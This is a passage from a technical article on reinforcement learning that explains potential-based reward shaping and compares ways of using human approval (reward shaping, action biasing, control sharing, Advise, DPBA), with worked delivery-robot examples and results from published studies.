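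This is again equivalent to changing the starting values, as one update shows. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, Φ(s, a) is 2, Φ(s′, a′) is 3 and every Q-value starts at 0. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so the shaped agent's error is −1 + 0.7 + 0 − 0 = −0.3. An unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ has the same error, −1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = −0.3. With a step size of 0.5, the shaped estimate goes from 0 to −0.15 and the unshaped one from 2 to 1.85, so they still differ by 2.

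But the advice now changes the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, and an agent that ignores this can choose badly. Suppose the overseer correctly advises the robot to cross the courtyard by giving that action a potential of 6 and all others 0. The shaped Q-value for crossing approaches 9 − 6 = 3, while the one for going to the desk approaches 4, so a greedy robot would go to the desk even though crossing is better.

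The robot has to add the potential back when it chooses, using a biased greedy rule:

choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

This restores the original values of 4 and 9. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) also makes this correction a condition of policy invariance. The correction has to stay in place after training, because a robot that then stopped using the advice to choose actions would go back to the desk.

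Look-back advice avoids the biased rule. It compares the current action with the previous one, which I will write here as a₋₁ in state s₋₁:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋₁, a₋₁)/γ

The previous potential counts as zero on the first step. With the same advice as before, the robot gets 6 for crossing and loses 6/0.9, or 6.67, on the next step. Crossing and ringing is therefore worth 6 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.67) = 9, and the desk is still worth 4, so an ordinary greedy choice works. In general, the shaping rewards from any point onward add up to −Φ(s₋₁, a₋₁)/γ, provided the last potential is subtracted before the episode ends. The current action doesn't affect this total.

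This cancellation is exact for complete returns but can fail if the agent updates one step at a time. Suppose the lobby also has a side door to the courtyard, using it earns a reward of 1, and the overseer's advice still gives the main door a bonus of 6. The side door is better, with a true value of 10 compared with 9. But the robot keeps only one estimate for ringing the bell, whichever door it used. The later deduction of the main door's bonus lowers that shared estimate, so both doors look worse, but only the main door receives the bonus. One-step updates therefore leave the main door ahead by 5. The robot can avoid this by learning from complete returns or by treating its previous action as part of the state.

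Wiewiora and colleagues tested their methods in a 10 by 10 gridworld, where the agent moves one square at a time. They argue from theory and experiment that the choice between look-ahead and look-back advice should depend on the properties of the potential function. One reason follows from the formulas. If the potential depends only on the state, look-back advice gives the same reward for every action in that state, so the agent finds out whether it chose well only on the next step. Look-ahead advice rewards the agent immediately for reaching a better state. If the potential ranks actions, look-ahead advice influences even the agent's first choice, but it acts only as a starting value, whose effect fades as the agent learns. Look-back advice doesn't influence the first choice but rewards the favoured action each time the agent takes it.

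### Why a perfect potential can still teach slowly

Policy invariance doesn't guarantee faster learning. The theorem holds for a potential of zero everywhere, which has no effect, and for one that scores dead ends highly. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, note that the theorem doesn't identify a preferred potential and that a badly designed one can hinder training. Potentials based on distance to the goal have greatly sped up learning in gridworlds, but few tasks have such an obvious measure of progress.

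Ng and colleagues suggested using the true value of each state under the best policy as its potential. For the robot, this is 9 in the lobby and 10 in the courtyard. Crossing and ringing then each give a shaped reward of 0, while the desk gives −5 and the bench −10. The robot can tell good actions from bad ones by their immediate rewards, before its value estimates have been updated back from the workshop. An overseer who knew all these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the overseer would approximate them.

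Müller and Kudenko showed that even this ideal potential works only if the initial Q-values suit it. Suppose the robot's Q-values all start at −6 and it uses the desk first. The desk's estimate rises toward −5 while the courtyard's stays at −6, so a greedy robot never crosses the courtyard. If the Q-values start at 1 instead, ringing the bell lowers that action's estimate to 0.5, so the robot tries something else, such as the bench, on its next visit to the courtyard. Starting slightly below zero avoids both problems, because one try then raises a good action's estimate and lowers a bad one's.

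The paper tested this in a 25 by 25 gridworld where only the goal gave a reward. With the ideal potential, agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 converged fast but took many more steps to become stable. Starting very close to zero solved that problem. The paper gives this value as 0.01, but it also explains that the initial values should be pessimistic about the best actions, which implies a value just below zero.

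A difference of 1 matters this much because shaping rewards far from the goal are tiny. When the surrounding estimates are all still at their initial value, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

If γ is 0.95 and Q_init is −1, the threshold is −0.05. A step in the wrong direction from 40 squares away gives a shaping reward of about −0.013, which is above the threshold. The agent's estimate of that step's value therefore rises, and a greedy agent repeats it.

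### Shifting the potential

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This preserves the differences between those states but changes each ordinary shaping reward by the same amount, b. The shifted potential is

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where r is the reward for an ordinary step. If γ is 0.95, Q_init is −1 and ordinary steps pay nothing, b is −0.05 and every potential rises by 1. By Wiewiora's theorem, the agent then behaves exactly as if its Q-values had started at 0. Designers can make this change without touching the initial Q-values, which are hard to control in a neural network.

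They tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1 in a gridworld whose potential correctly measured the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial value. When each step instead gave a reward of −1, again only one shift helped, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others not at all.

The failures came from the way episodes ended. With an initial value of 0, cancelling a penalty of 1 per step requires lowering every potential by 20. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so ending an episode brings a bonus of around 20, even if it ended because time ran out. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The theorem still guaranteed the right policy eventually, but in these runs the shaping reward drew the agent away from it.

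The researchers also tested the shift on DQN, with ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of -1. The potential was the car's speed. The agent reliably solved the task only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart and gets a reward of 1 for each step. Shifts of zero or below led to faster learning than no shaping, while positive shifts left performance near zero. Both are small, standard problems. The researchers did not try to match the networks' initial Q-values exactly, because those estimates drift before the agent visits the relevant states.

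Shaping can also penalize progress when the potential rises gradually. If γ is 0.9, moving from a potential of 9 to 9.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 9.5 − 9, or −0.45. From a potential of 9, only an increase of more than 1 gives a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially. If each step toward the goal multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ, every such step gives a positive reward, however far away the goal is.

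### When preserving the best policy gets in the way

The guarantee can also deprive an agent of useful guidance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses can cause behavior like the bicycle's circling. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with one such bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

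Several methods convert a curiosity bonus into a form that preserves the best policy. One gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the end of the episode, another subtracts each bonus after a delay, and a third gradually reduces the bonuses to zero during training. All three had worked in simpler environments, but Forbes and colleagues found that none outperformed the unmodified bonus in Montezuma's Revenge.

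Discounting makes it especially awkward to cancel bonuses at the end of a long episode. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 that the agent received 500 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 152. The discounted bonus and penalty sum to zero, but the agent has to learn from one very large penalty that depends on everything it did before.

Forbes and colleagues' alternative, ADOPS, does not need to subtract the bonus later. It uses the agent's own value estimates to check whether a bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one, or the reverse, and adjusts the bonus only then. Different actions can therefore lead to different total bonuses, which potential-based methods do not allow. ADOPS outperformed both the unmodified bonus and the earlier methods in Montezuma's Revenge. Its proof starts from an ideal version that knows the true values, but a real agent has only its own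 estimates. These are least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

Theory is little help in predicting when shaping will speed up learning. Bahrpeyma describes an analysis by Laud and DeJong (2003) based on the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. If shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task instead of the whole task. The robot's ideal potential shortens the horizon to a single decision, but Müller and Kudenko's experiments show that an agent with unsuitable initial values can still fail to use the information.

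## Does human approval work better as a reward or as a bias on the choice of action?

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but someone has to supply the potential function. Most people would find it easier to watch the agent and press a button to approve or disapprove of what it just did. A designer can add this feedback to the task's reward or use it only to bias the agent's choice of action.

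In direct comparisons on small tasks, using the overseer's approval to gently bias the agent's choice of action usually worked better than adding it to the reward. But in one set of tests, agents that let approval alone determine an action did worse than agents that received it as reward.

### How TAMER predicts approval

TAMER (Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) uses button presses to train a model H(s, a) of how strongly the overseer would approve of action a in state s. In its simplest form, each press labels the step the agent has just taken, and several presses count as stronger approval. The program then fits H to these labels by regression. If H is a table and the overseer has rated crossing the courtyard +2, +1 and +2, the best fit is the average, about 1.7. In larger tasks, engineers use a model that also predicts approval in states the overseer has never rated.

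A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest H and does not plan ahead. This can work only if the overseer has already taken the future into account. Knox and Stone (2010) defend this assumption in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a person watching an agent has some idea where its behaviour will lead. Crossing the courtyard earns the delivery robot no immediate reward, but an overseer who knows about the workshop approves at once. H can therefore favour the courtyard after one rated crossing, whereas Q-learning needed three.

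The drawback of human feedback is that people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and Stone call human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task's reward "poor yet flawless", since the task's reward defines the best behaviour. In their earlier work, 19 people trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. The agents soon drove reasonably well, but many agents that learned more slowly from the task's reward alone eventually overtook them.

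### Four ways to add approval to a task's reward

Knox and Stone wanted TAMER's fast early learning without its lower peak performance. They had people train the model H first, then used it to help an agent that was learning from the task's reward. Four of the eight combinations they tried worked well.

The table shows how each method behaves when the overseer is mistaken. Suppose H is 1 for using the front desk and 0 for everything else, and the weight β is fixed at 6, or at 0.5 for control sharing. The robot uses Q-learning and tries every action often enough to learn its value. Without approval, its Q-values in the lobby would converge to 4 for the desk and 9 for the courtyard.

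| Method | Rule | Q-values (desk, courtyard) | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Add βH(s, a) to the reward | 10, 9 | Desk |
| Q augmentation | Add βH(s, a) to Q(s, a) when choosing and when updating | −2, 9 | Courtyard, by 9 to 4 |
| Action biasing | Add βH(s, a) to Q(s, a) only when choosing | 4, 9 | Desk, by 10 to 9 |
| Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest H; otherwise choose as usual | 4, 9 | Courtyard, but H sends it to the desk half the time |

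Q augmentation corrects the mistake even if no one reduces the weight β. The update moves the sum Q + βH toward the true value, so Q comes to offset the weighted approval βH. For an agent that stores its values in a table and selects actions by a greedy, epsilon-greedy or softmax rule, this is equivalent to look-ahead advice, in which the overseer's opinion acts as a starting value.

The other three methods need β to shrink. In the 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied it by 0.98 after every episode, which halves it in about 34 episodes and brings it close to zero after 500. Once β is that small, only the robot trained with reward shaping still has an inflated value to unlearn.

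### Mountain Car and Cart Pole

The main comparison is in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), which tested the four methods on Mountain Car and on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that applies each correction to recent actions too.

The Mountain Car experiments used models of approval from two trainers. One had performed near the middle of the 19 models, and the other had performed best. Each method had at least 40 runs of 500 episodes. The Cart Pole experiments used a single model, trained by one of the researchers, and each run lasted 150 episodes.

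To succeed fully, a method had to beat both the unaided Sarsa agent and an agent that simply followed H, in total reward over the run and in reward at the end of it. Action biasing and control sharing passed every test on both tasks. On Mountain Car they earned significantly more total reward than reward shaping and Q augmentation, though those two also improved on Sarsa. On Cart Pole, Q augmentation also passed every test but did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping made no significant difference there, even at the best weight the researchers tried.

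These results use the best weight for each method, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore compared how each method performed at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether the same weights worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

The useful weights could be large. For a later experiment, the researchers picked weights near the top of the effective range. For action biasing, these were 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on Cart Pole. H usually ranged from −2 to 2, so a weight of 100 could change an action's score by 200. A good agent loses only about 100 points in a whole episode of Mountain Car, so approval at that weight can initially override anything the agent has learned. For control sharing, the weights were 2 and 1. These are easier to guess because β is a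 probability, and any value of 1 or more makes the agent always follow H.

Knox and Stone concluded that approval helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly, and less when it has more effect on the Q-value updates. Q augmentation affects both, and its results fell in between. In their view, researchers who add approval to the reward mostly want to guide exploration, and biasing the choice of action does this directly while still letting the agent learn accurate values. Sarsa is on-policy, so its values become accurate only once the bias has faded.

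Reward shaping can also cause the same problem on Mountain Car as on the bicycle task. If the weighted approval for a good step exceeds the penalty of 1 per step, the car can earn more reward by taking longer to reach the goal, until the weight fades.

### Why the ranking may depend on fading and starting values

Unlike action biasing, Q augmentation alters the update, and it was also the only method whose weight stayed constant. Either difference could explain its weaker results.

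In the 2010 study, Knox and Stone emphasised shrinking the weight on human approval over time. Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing all had shrinking weights, and all three beat unaided Sarsa on both total and final reward. The four worst methods had no shrinking weight. The Cart Pole results support the later explanation, because Q augmentation, whose weight never shrank, did better there than reward shaping. The experiments could not separate the two explanations, because none tested Q augmentation with a shrinking weight or action biasing with a constant one.

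Q augmentation may also have produced weaker results because Q has to cancel H exactly. A table can do this, but both tasks have continuous states, so the agents used approximate models. On Cart Pole, H and Q were different kinds of model, and Q may not have been able to represent the values needed to cancel H.

The four methods that Knox and Stone dropped after 2010 also help explain what approval is good for. One trained the Q-values to match a multiple of H before learning began, which amounts to giving approved actions higher starting values. This helped a little when the agent's normal starting values were low, but it didn't consistently beat an unaided agent with optimistic starting values. Of the two methods that did worst, one added H as an extra input to the Q-values and the other gave the agent an extra action that meant "do whatever H recommends".

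The fourth method turned approval into a potential by giving each state the approval for its best action, and it had the least influence of any method. Knox and Stone suggest that people's approval reflects which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better. For example, an overseer may give the robot +2 for ringing the bell in the courtyard and +2 for crossing from the lobby, because each is the right thing to do at the time. The two states then get the same potential, so moving between them adds almost no reward.

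The agent's starting values also changed the ranking. Knox and Stone tried every method with Q-values starting at 0, which is optimistic when every step gives a reward of −1, and at about −120, which is pessimistic for a good driver. The unaided agent did better with the optimistic values, but nearly every combined method did better with the pessimistic ones. With optimistic values, only reward shaping consistently beat the unaided agent's final performance. The 2012 tests used only pessimistic values, so their ranking applies only to agents that start with them.

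The earlier two-action example, in which A pays 0.5 and B pays 1, shows why optimism and a bias work against each other. Suppose the overseer rightly prefers B and biases only the first choice toward it. If both estimates start at 0, the agent tries B, whose estimate rises to 0.5, and it stays with B after the bias is gone. If both estimates start at 2, trying B lowers its estimate to 1.5 and makes A look better. The agent then tries A twice before settling on B, just as it would have without the overseer.

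With pessimistic values, the benefit of the help also seemed to last. After 1,000 episodes, the unaided agent still did worse than almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500.

### Advise treats approval as evidence

Action biasing treats approval as a number of points to add to a Q-value, and the designer has to decide how many. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating it as evidence about which action is best. In their method, Advise, the overseer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. If d is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is best is

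C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The calculation starts with even odds that an action is best, before any labels arrive. A "right" label is C/(1 − C) times as likely when the action is best as when it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by that amount, and a "wrong" label divides them by it. If C, the chance that a label is correct, is 0.8, each net "right" label multiplies the odds by 4. With two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones (d = 2), the odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

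If C is 0.55, the same two labels give a probability of only 0.60, and reaching 0.94 takes a lead of 14 labels. At C = 0.5 the labels are no better than chance, so the probability stays at one half however many there are.

Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so eleven "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones have the same effect as a single "right" label. An action with no labels stays at even odds.

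Griffith and colleagues also assume that the overseer has just one best action in mind for each state, so labels for one action affect the probabilities of the others. Each action's probability is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^d. If one of four actions has d = 2 and the others have no labels, its probability at C = 0.8 is 16/19, or 0.84.

### Combining the overseer's policy with the agent's

The labels give one policy and the agent's own experience gives another. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1, as *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) writes out in full:

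P(a) = P_agent(a) × P_labels(a) / Σ P_agent(b) × P_labels(b)

Suppose the robot's experience gives the courtyard a probability of 0.3 and the desk 0.7, and the overseer has twice labelled crossing the courtyard "right". With C = 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 and 0.7 × 0.06, so the robot crosses 87% of the time. With C = 0.55, it crosses 39% of the time. If the overseer hasn't labelled anything in a state, every action has the same label probability, so the agent's own policy is unchanged.

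Advise is closely related to action biasing. If the agent's own policy is a softmax over Q-values at temperature T, multiplying the policies gives the same result as adding

T × d × ln(C/(1 − C))

to each action's Q-value at the moment of choice. At T = 1, each net "right" label adds 1.39 points if C is 0.8 and 0.20 points if C is 0.55. The overseer's reliability therefore determines the weight that a designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

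The agent in Griffith and colleagues' experiments used Bayesian Q-learning instead of softmax. This method keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value to represent uncertainty in the estimate. The agent drew many samples from these distributions and counted how often each action had the highest value, which gave the probabilities that Advise needs.

### Results on Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping on tiny versions of two video games. Pac-Man had a 5 by 5 grid, two food pellets and one ghost. Frogger had a 4 by 4 grid, two cars and two water hazards. Winning either game added 500 points and losing subtracted 500.

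The overseer was a program that labelled the agent's actions using the best action in each state, which a person had marked beforehand. This let the researchers set how often it gave a label, L, and how often the label was correct, C. Their rival methods stored feedback in a table instead of fitting a TAMER model, so approval in one state had no effect on similar states. The researchers tuned these methods for perfect feedback and kept the same settings in the other conditions.

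The figures below show each method's gain in total reward over 300 episodes, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Zero means the method earned the same total reward as the unaided agent.

| Labels | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
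| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The original table seems to swap two of these conditions. Its header gives L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 for "reduced consistency" and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 for "reduced frequency", while the paper's text and graphs pair them the other way round. The values above follow the text and graphs. They also fit the results better, since occasional labels that are always correct would be unlikely to make all three rivals worse than no help in Pac-Man.

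Advise led most clearly when the labels were perfect. When the labels were only slightly better than chance, it performed about as well as the unaided agent, while all three rivals did worse than the unaided agent in Pac-Man. Control sharing also did worse than that baseline in Frogger, and in Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8.

In that last condition, action biasing clearly beat Advise, by 0.25 to 0.13. According to Griffith and colleagues, action biasing followed the overseer more closely than the labels justified, but labels were frequent enough for this to help. Overconfidence in the labels also helped in another of their experiments, with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, where Advise learned faster when it was set to treat the labels as perfectly reliable than when it was given the true figure. They warn that such overconfidence can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

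The table only partly supports Knox and Stone's ranking. Action biasing scored higher than reward shaping in all eight rows, though often by less than the variation between runs. But control sharing, which also acts only on the choice of action, scored lower than reward shaping in every row. A possible explanation is that control sharing lets either the overseer or the agent decide each step, so it cannot combine their knowledge. This fits Knox and Stone's 2010 finding that action biasing earned significantly more total reward than control sharing, although they found no clear leader in 2012.

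Griffith and colleagues call the reward shaping results misleading because the agent could get stuck in endless loops when labels were rare or wrong. In Frogger, any reward above 1 for a "right" label caused this, so they had to keep the reward at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost broke the loop.

### What happens when the settings are wrong

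The rival methods did poorly at C = 0.55 partly because of how they were tuned. Griffith and colleagues varied the number of points that action biasing gave for each label. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points helped at C = 0.8 but made the agent perform far worse than an unaided one at C = 0.55. The best setting they tried at C = 0.55 was 0, which means ignoring the overseer.

The best settings for the other three methods also depended on the size of the task. The researchers enlarged Frogger to a 6 by 6 grid with four cars, where the simulated overseer covered 33,360 states, and changed nothing else. Advise still helped, but the other methods had almost no effect. Their influence faded on a schedule that suited the small game, and in the larger one it ended before the agent had learned enough. Advise needs no schedule, because the agent's own policy gains influence as its estimates become more certain.

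But Advise needs an estimate of C, the trainer's reliability. When the true value was 0.8 and the researchers set it to 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than it did without labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested simulated trainers of varying reliability in a 5 by 5 Pac-Man game. Assuming a fixed C of 0.8 for all of them severely hurt performance, while estimating each trainer's reliability during learning clearly helped.

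This follows from the formula. A trainer whose labels are correct 20% of the time is as informative as one who is correct 80% of the time, as long as the agent knows the rate, because a "wrong" label from the first trainer is good evidence that the action is right. If the agent assumes this trainer is correct 80% of the time, each label multiplies the odds by 4 in the direction the label indicates, which is usually wrong.

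Estimating C doesn't correct for an overseer who is sincerely mistaken. Advise assumes that the overseer knows the best action and that errors come from slips in communicating it. An overseer who prefers the front desk will label it "right" every time. After ten such labels at C = 0.8, the odds in favour of the desk are over a million to one, and unlike the weight in action biasing, they never fade. The robot would need equally strong evidence from its own deliveries to overrule the labels.

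Unlike a person, a simulated overseer never gets tired and always labels the action that the agent has just taken. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls for further tests with human users for this reason. Cederborg and colleagues did validate Advise with human trainers in 2015, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). The 2021 survey describes experiments by Krening and Feigh in which people either criticised an agent's actions or told it what to do. Telling it what to do took less training time, led to better performance and gave people a better experience, so "right" and "wrong" labels may not be the best use of an overseer's time.

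### Does the ranking hold on larger tasks?

The original version of Advise cannot handle large tasks because it learns nothing about a state until someone labels an action there. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) replaced the label counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is best. They tested it on a simulated robot arm with five possible actions, using an already trained agent as the overseer. They compared it with DQN-TAMER, a neural-network version of Knox and Stone's approach.

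Finding good settings by trial and error takes a lot of work when a person has to give the feedback, so the researchers averaged results over 100 random settings. With perfect labels, their method scored 11% higher than DQN-TAMER and 16% higher than an unaided agent. When 75% of the labels were correct, the three did not differ significantly. When 60% were correct, DQN-TAMER did 6% worse than the unaided agent, while their method did about as well as the unaided agent. This resembles the pattern in Pac-Man, but the researchers gave their method the true reliability of the labels, and DQN-TAMER had no such setting. They also didn't test reward shaping.

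Later researchers have often taken the ranking as settled. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024), for example, states that influencing an agent's actions tends to be more effective than changing its rewards or values, and builds on that premise. Work from 2025 and 2026 on larger tasks gives the premise some support but does not confirm it.

The closest recent comparison is in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The overseer is GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text. At a few points in training, it reviews recent steps and suggests a better action for each. Training then pulls the agent's policy toward these suggestions, and for most tasks the pull stops after 30,000 steps. The paper compares this method with two that train a reward model on a vision-language model's judgements of the agent's behaviour.

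The suggested actions did about as well as the learned rewards on two simulated robot tasks and better on a third, in which the robot sweeps a cube into a hole. Their larger advantage was that the overseer judged only 1,500 samples, compared with 250,000 and 640,000 for the reward models. Wu and colleagues conclude that advice on actions is more effective than reward shaping. But the methods also differed in what the overseer provided, and only the suggestions could introduce untried actions. The suggestions were also part of the training objective, so the comparison did not test action biasing. In a separate test, raising the weight on the suggestions from 50 to 100 noticeably reduced the success rate.

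*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from a method that resembles control sharing. A small language model suggests actions to an agent that must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent mixes the model's action probabilities with its own, giving the model more weight when it is more certain. On an 8 by 8 grid, the guided agent succeeded in 99.7% of its 1,000 training episodes, while the unguided agent never succeeded.

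This result is little evidence of how well the agent learned. The researchers trained the language model on the output of a planning program that finds the shortest route, and it chose the same action as the planner 99% of the time. On the 4 by 4 grid, only one training episode in 1,000 failed, although the agent didn't update its own policy until it had finished 50 episodes, so the language model must have been solving the task from the start. The results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers didn't test a method that used the model's advice as reward.

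A result from robotics goes against the advice to leave the value updates alone. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a robot learns to route a cable with human help. The method keeps exploration close to actions people have taken, but it also uses human data to shape the robot's value estimates. About five minutes into training, a version without value shaping had reasonable estimates for steps near the end of the task but badly underestimated the earlier ones, because value had not yet spread back from the goal. The same delay kept the delivery robot at the front desk. The comparison follows the estimates along a single successful run, so it shows how value shaping can help but not how often it does. It suggests that human guidance may be useful in the value estimates as well as in the choice of action when tasks are long.

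## What changes when the bias is still being learned while the agent trains?

The proofs about fixed potentials, and most of the tests of human approval, assume that the guidance is finished before training starts. An overseer who gives advice during training keeps changing the potential function, or the model H that predicts approval. If the potential scores only states, the best policy stays the same as long as the potential value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one used when it entered. If the potential scores actions, wrong advice can make a worse action look best, and the direct correction for this slows learning. The same rating from a person can also mean different things early and late in training.

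### Keeping the payments matched

Devlin and Kudenko extended potential-based shaping to changing potentials in 2012. In their version, which Bahrpeyma restates with its conditions, the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential when the agent arrived in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The program computes the potential once, when the agent arrives in a state, and uses that value for both the bonus and the later deduction.

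Suppose the courtyard's potential is 3 when the delivery robot enters from the lobby, whose potential is 0. The robot receives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. While it is there, the overseer raises the courtyard's potential to 9. If the robot now rings the bell, the program deducts the old potential of 3, so crossing and ringing is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as without shaping. If the program deducted the new potential instead, the total would be 2.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.6, and the desk, at 4, would look better.

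Designers who fade out a shaping reward can make a similar mistake. The natural method is to multiply the whole shaping reward by a shrinking weight w. If w falls from 1 to 0.5 while the robot is in the courtyard, the robot receives 2.7 for entering but loses only 1.5 for leaving, which is worth 1.35 from the lobby. It keeps the other 1.35. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight has to go inside the potential:

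F = γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s)

The robot then receives 1.35 for entering, and the later deduction cancels it.

Bonuses and deductions can also become mismatched when an agent learns from stored experience. Many neural-network agents store past steps and learn from each one repeatedly. If the program updates the bonus for arriving in a state but keeps the old deduction for the previous state, the cancellation fails. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the fixed form of shaping, but the learning problem then changes slightly each time the potential does. Bahrpeyma considers the effect on learning unresolved.

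Even with matched shaping rewards, a change in potential can mislead the agent for a while. Suppose the robot has learned the true values of 4 for the desk and 9 for the courtyard, and the overseer raises the lobby's potential from 0 to 6. The correct shaped values are now −2 and 3. With a step size of 0.5, three more crossings lower the courtyard's estimate to 3.75. The desk's estimate is still 4, so a greedy robot uses the desk. That delivery gives a shaped reward of 4 − 6 = −2 and lowers the desk's estimate to 1, after which the robot goes back to crossing. The best policy never changed, but the robot made one bad delivery because it had updated its estimate for the courtyard since the change and not its estimate for the desk.

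### Learning a potential from advice

People usually have opinions about actions, which can be hard to express as potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states. If she gives both states a potential of 1, and the action leads from one to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so her advice has no effect on that step. She would rather state the extra reward directly and have a program find a suitable potential.

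Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), learns that potential during training. For the shaping reward to equal the advice, the potential must satisfy

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a)

which rearranges to

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Q-values satisfy the same kind of equation, with the task's reward where this one has the negated advice. The agent can therefore learn Φ as a second set of Q-values, with its own step size η:

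Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η [ −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Suppose the overseer gives the robot a reward of 1 each for crossing the courtyard and ringing the bell. If the robot always rings after crossing, Φ settles at −1 for ringing and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 for crossing. The shaping reward for crossing is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, and the shaping reward for ringing is also 1, as the overseer wanted.

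An agent trained with a potential over actions normally has to add the potential to its Q-values when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that with DPBA, the agent needs to add only the potential's initial values. If those values are all zero, the agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value.

Their experiments seemed to confirm this. In a 20 by 20 gridworld with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as ordinary reward got worse over time because it learned to collect the advice reward forever. With their discount factor of 0.99, moving down and up repeatedly is worth about 50, compared with 1 for reaching a goal with a reward of 1. The DPBA agent received the same advice and learned significantly faster than an agent without advice.

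In the second task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps, and the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With the best discount factor for each method, DPBA averaged about 9,180 steps per episode over the whole run. Agents that received the advice as ordinary reward averaged 6,821, and those without advice averaged 3,122. The advice was good in both tasks, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent would recover from bad advice, which the guarantee was supposed to ensure.

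### Why starting the potential at zero does not help

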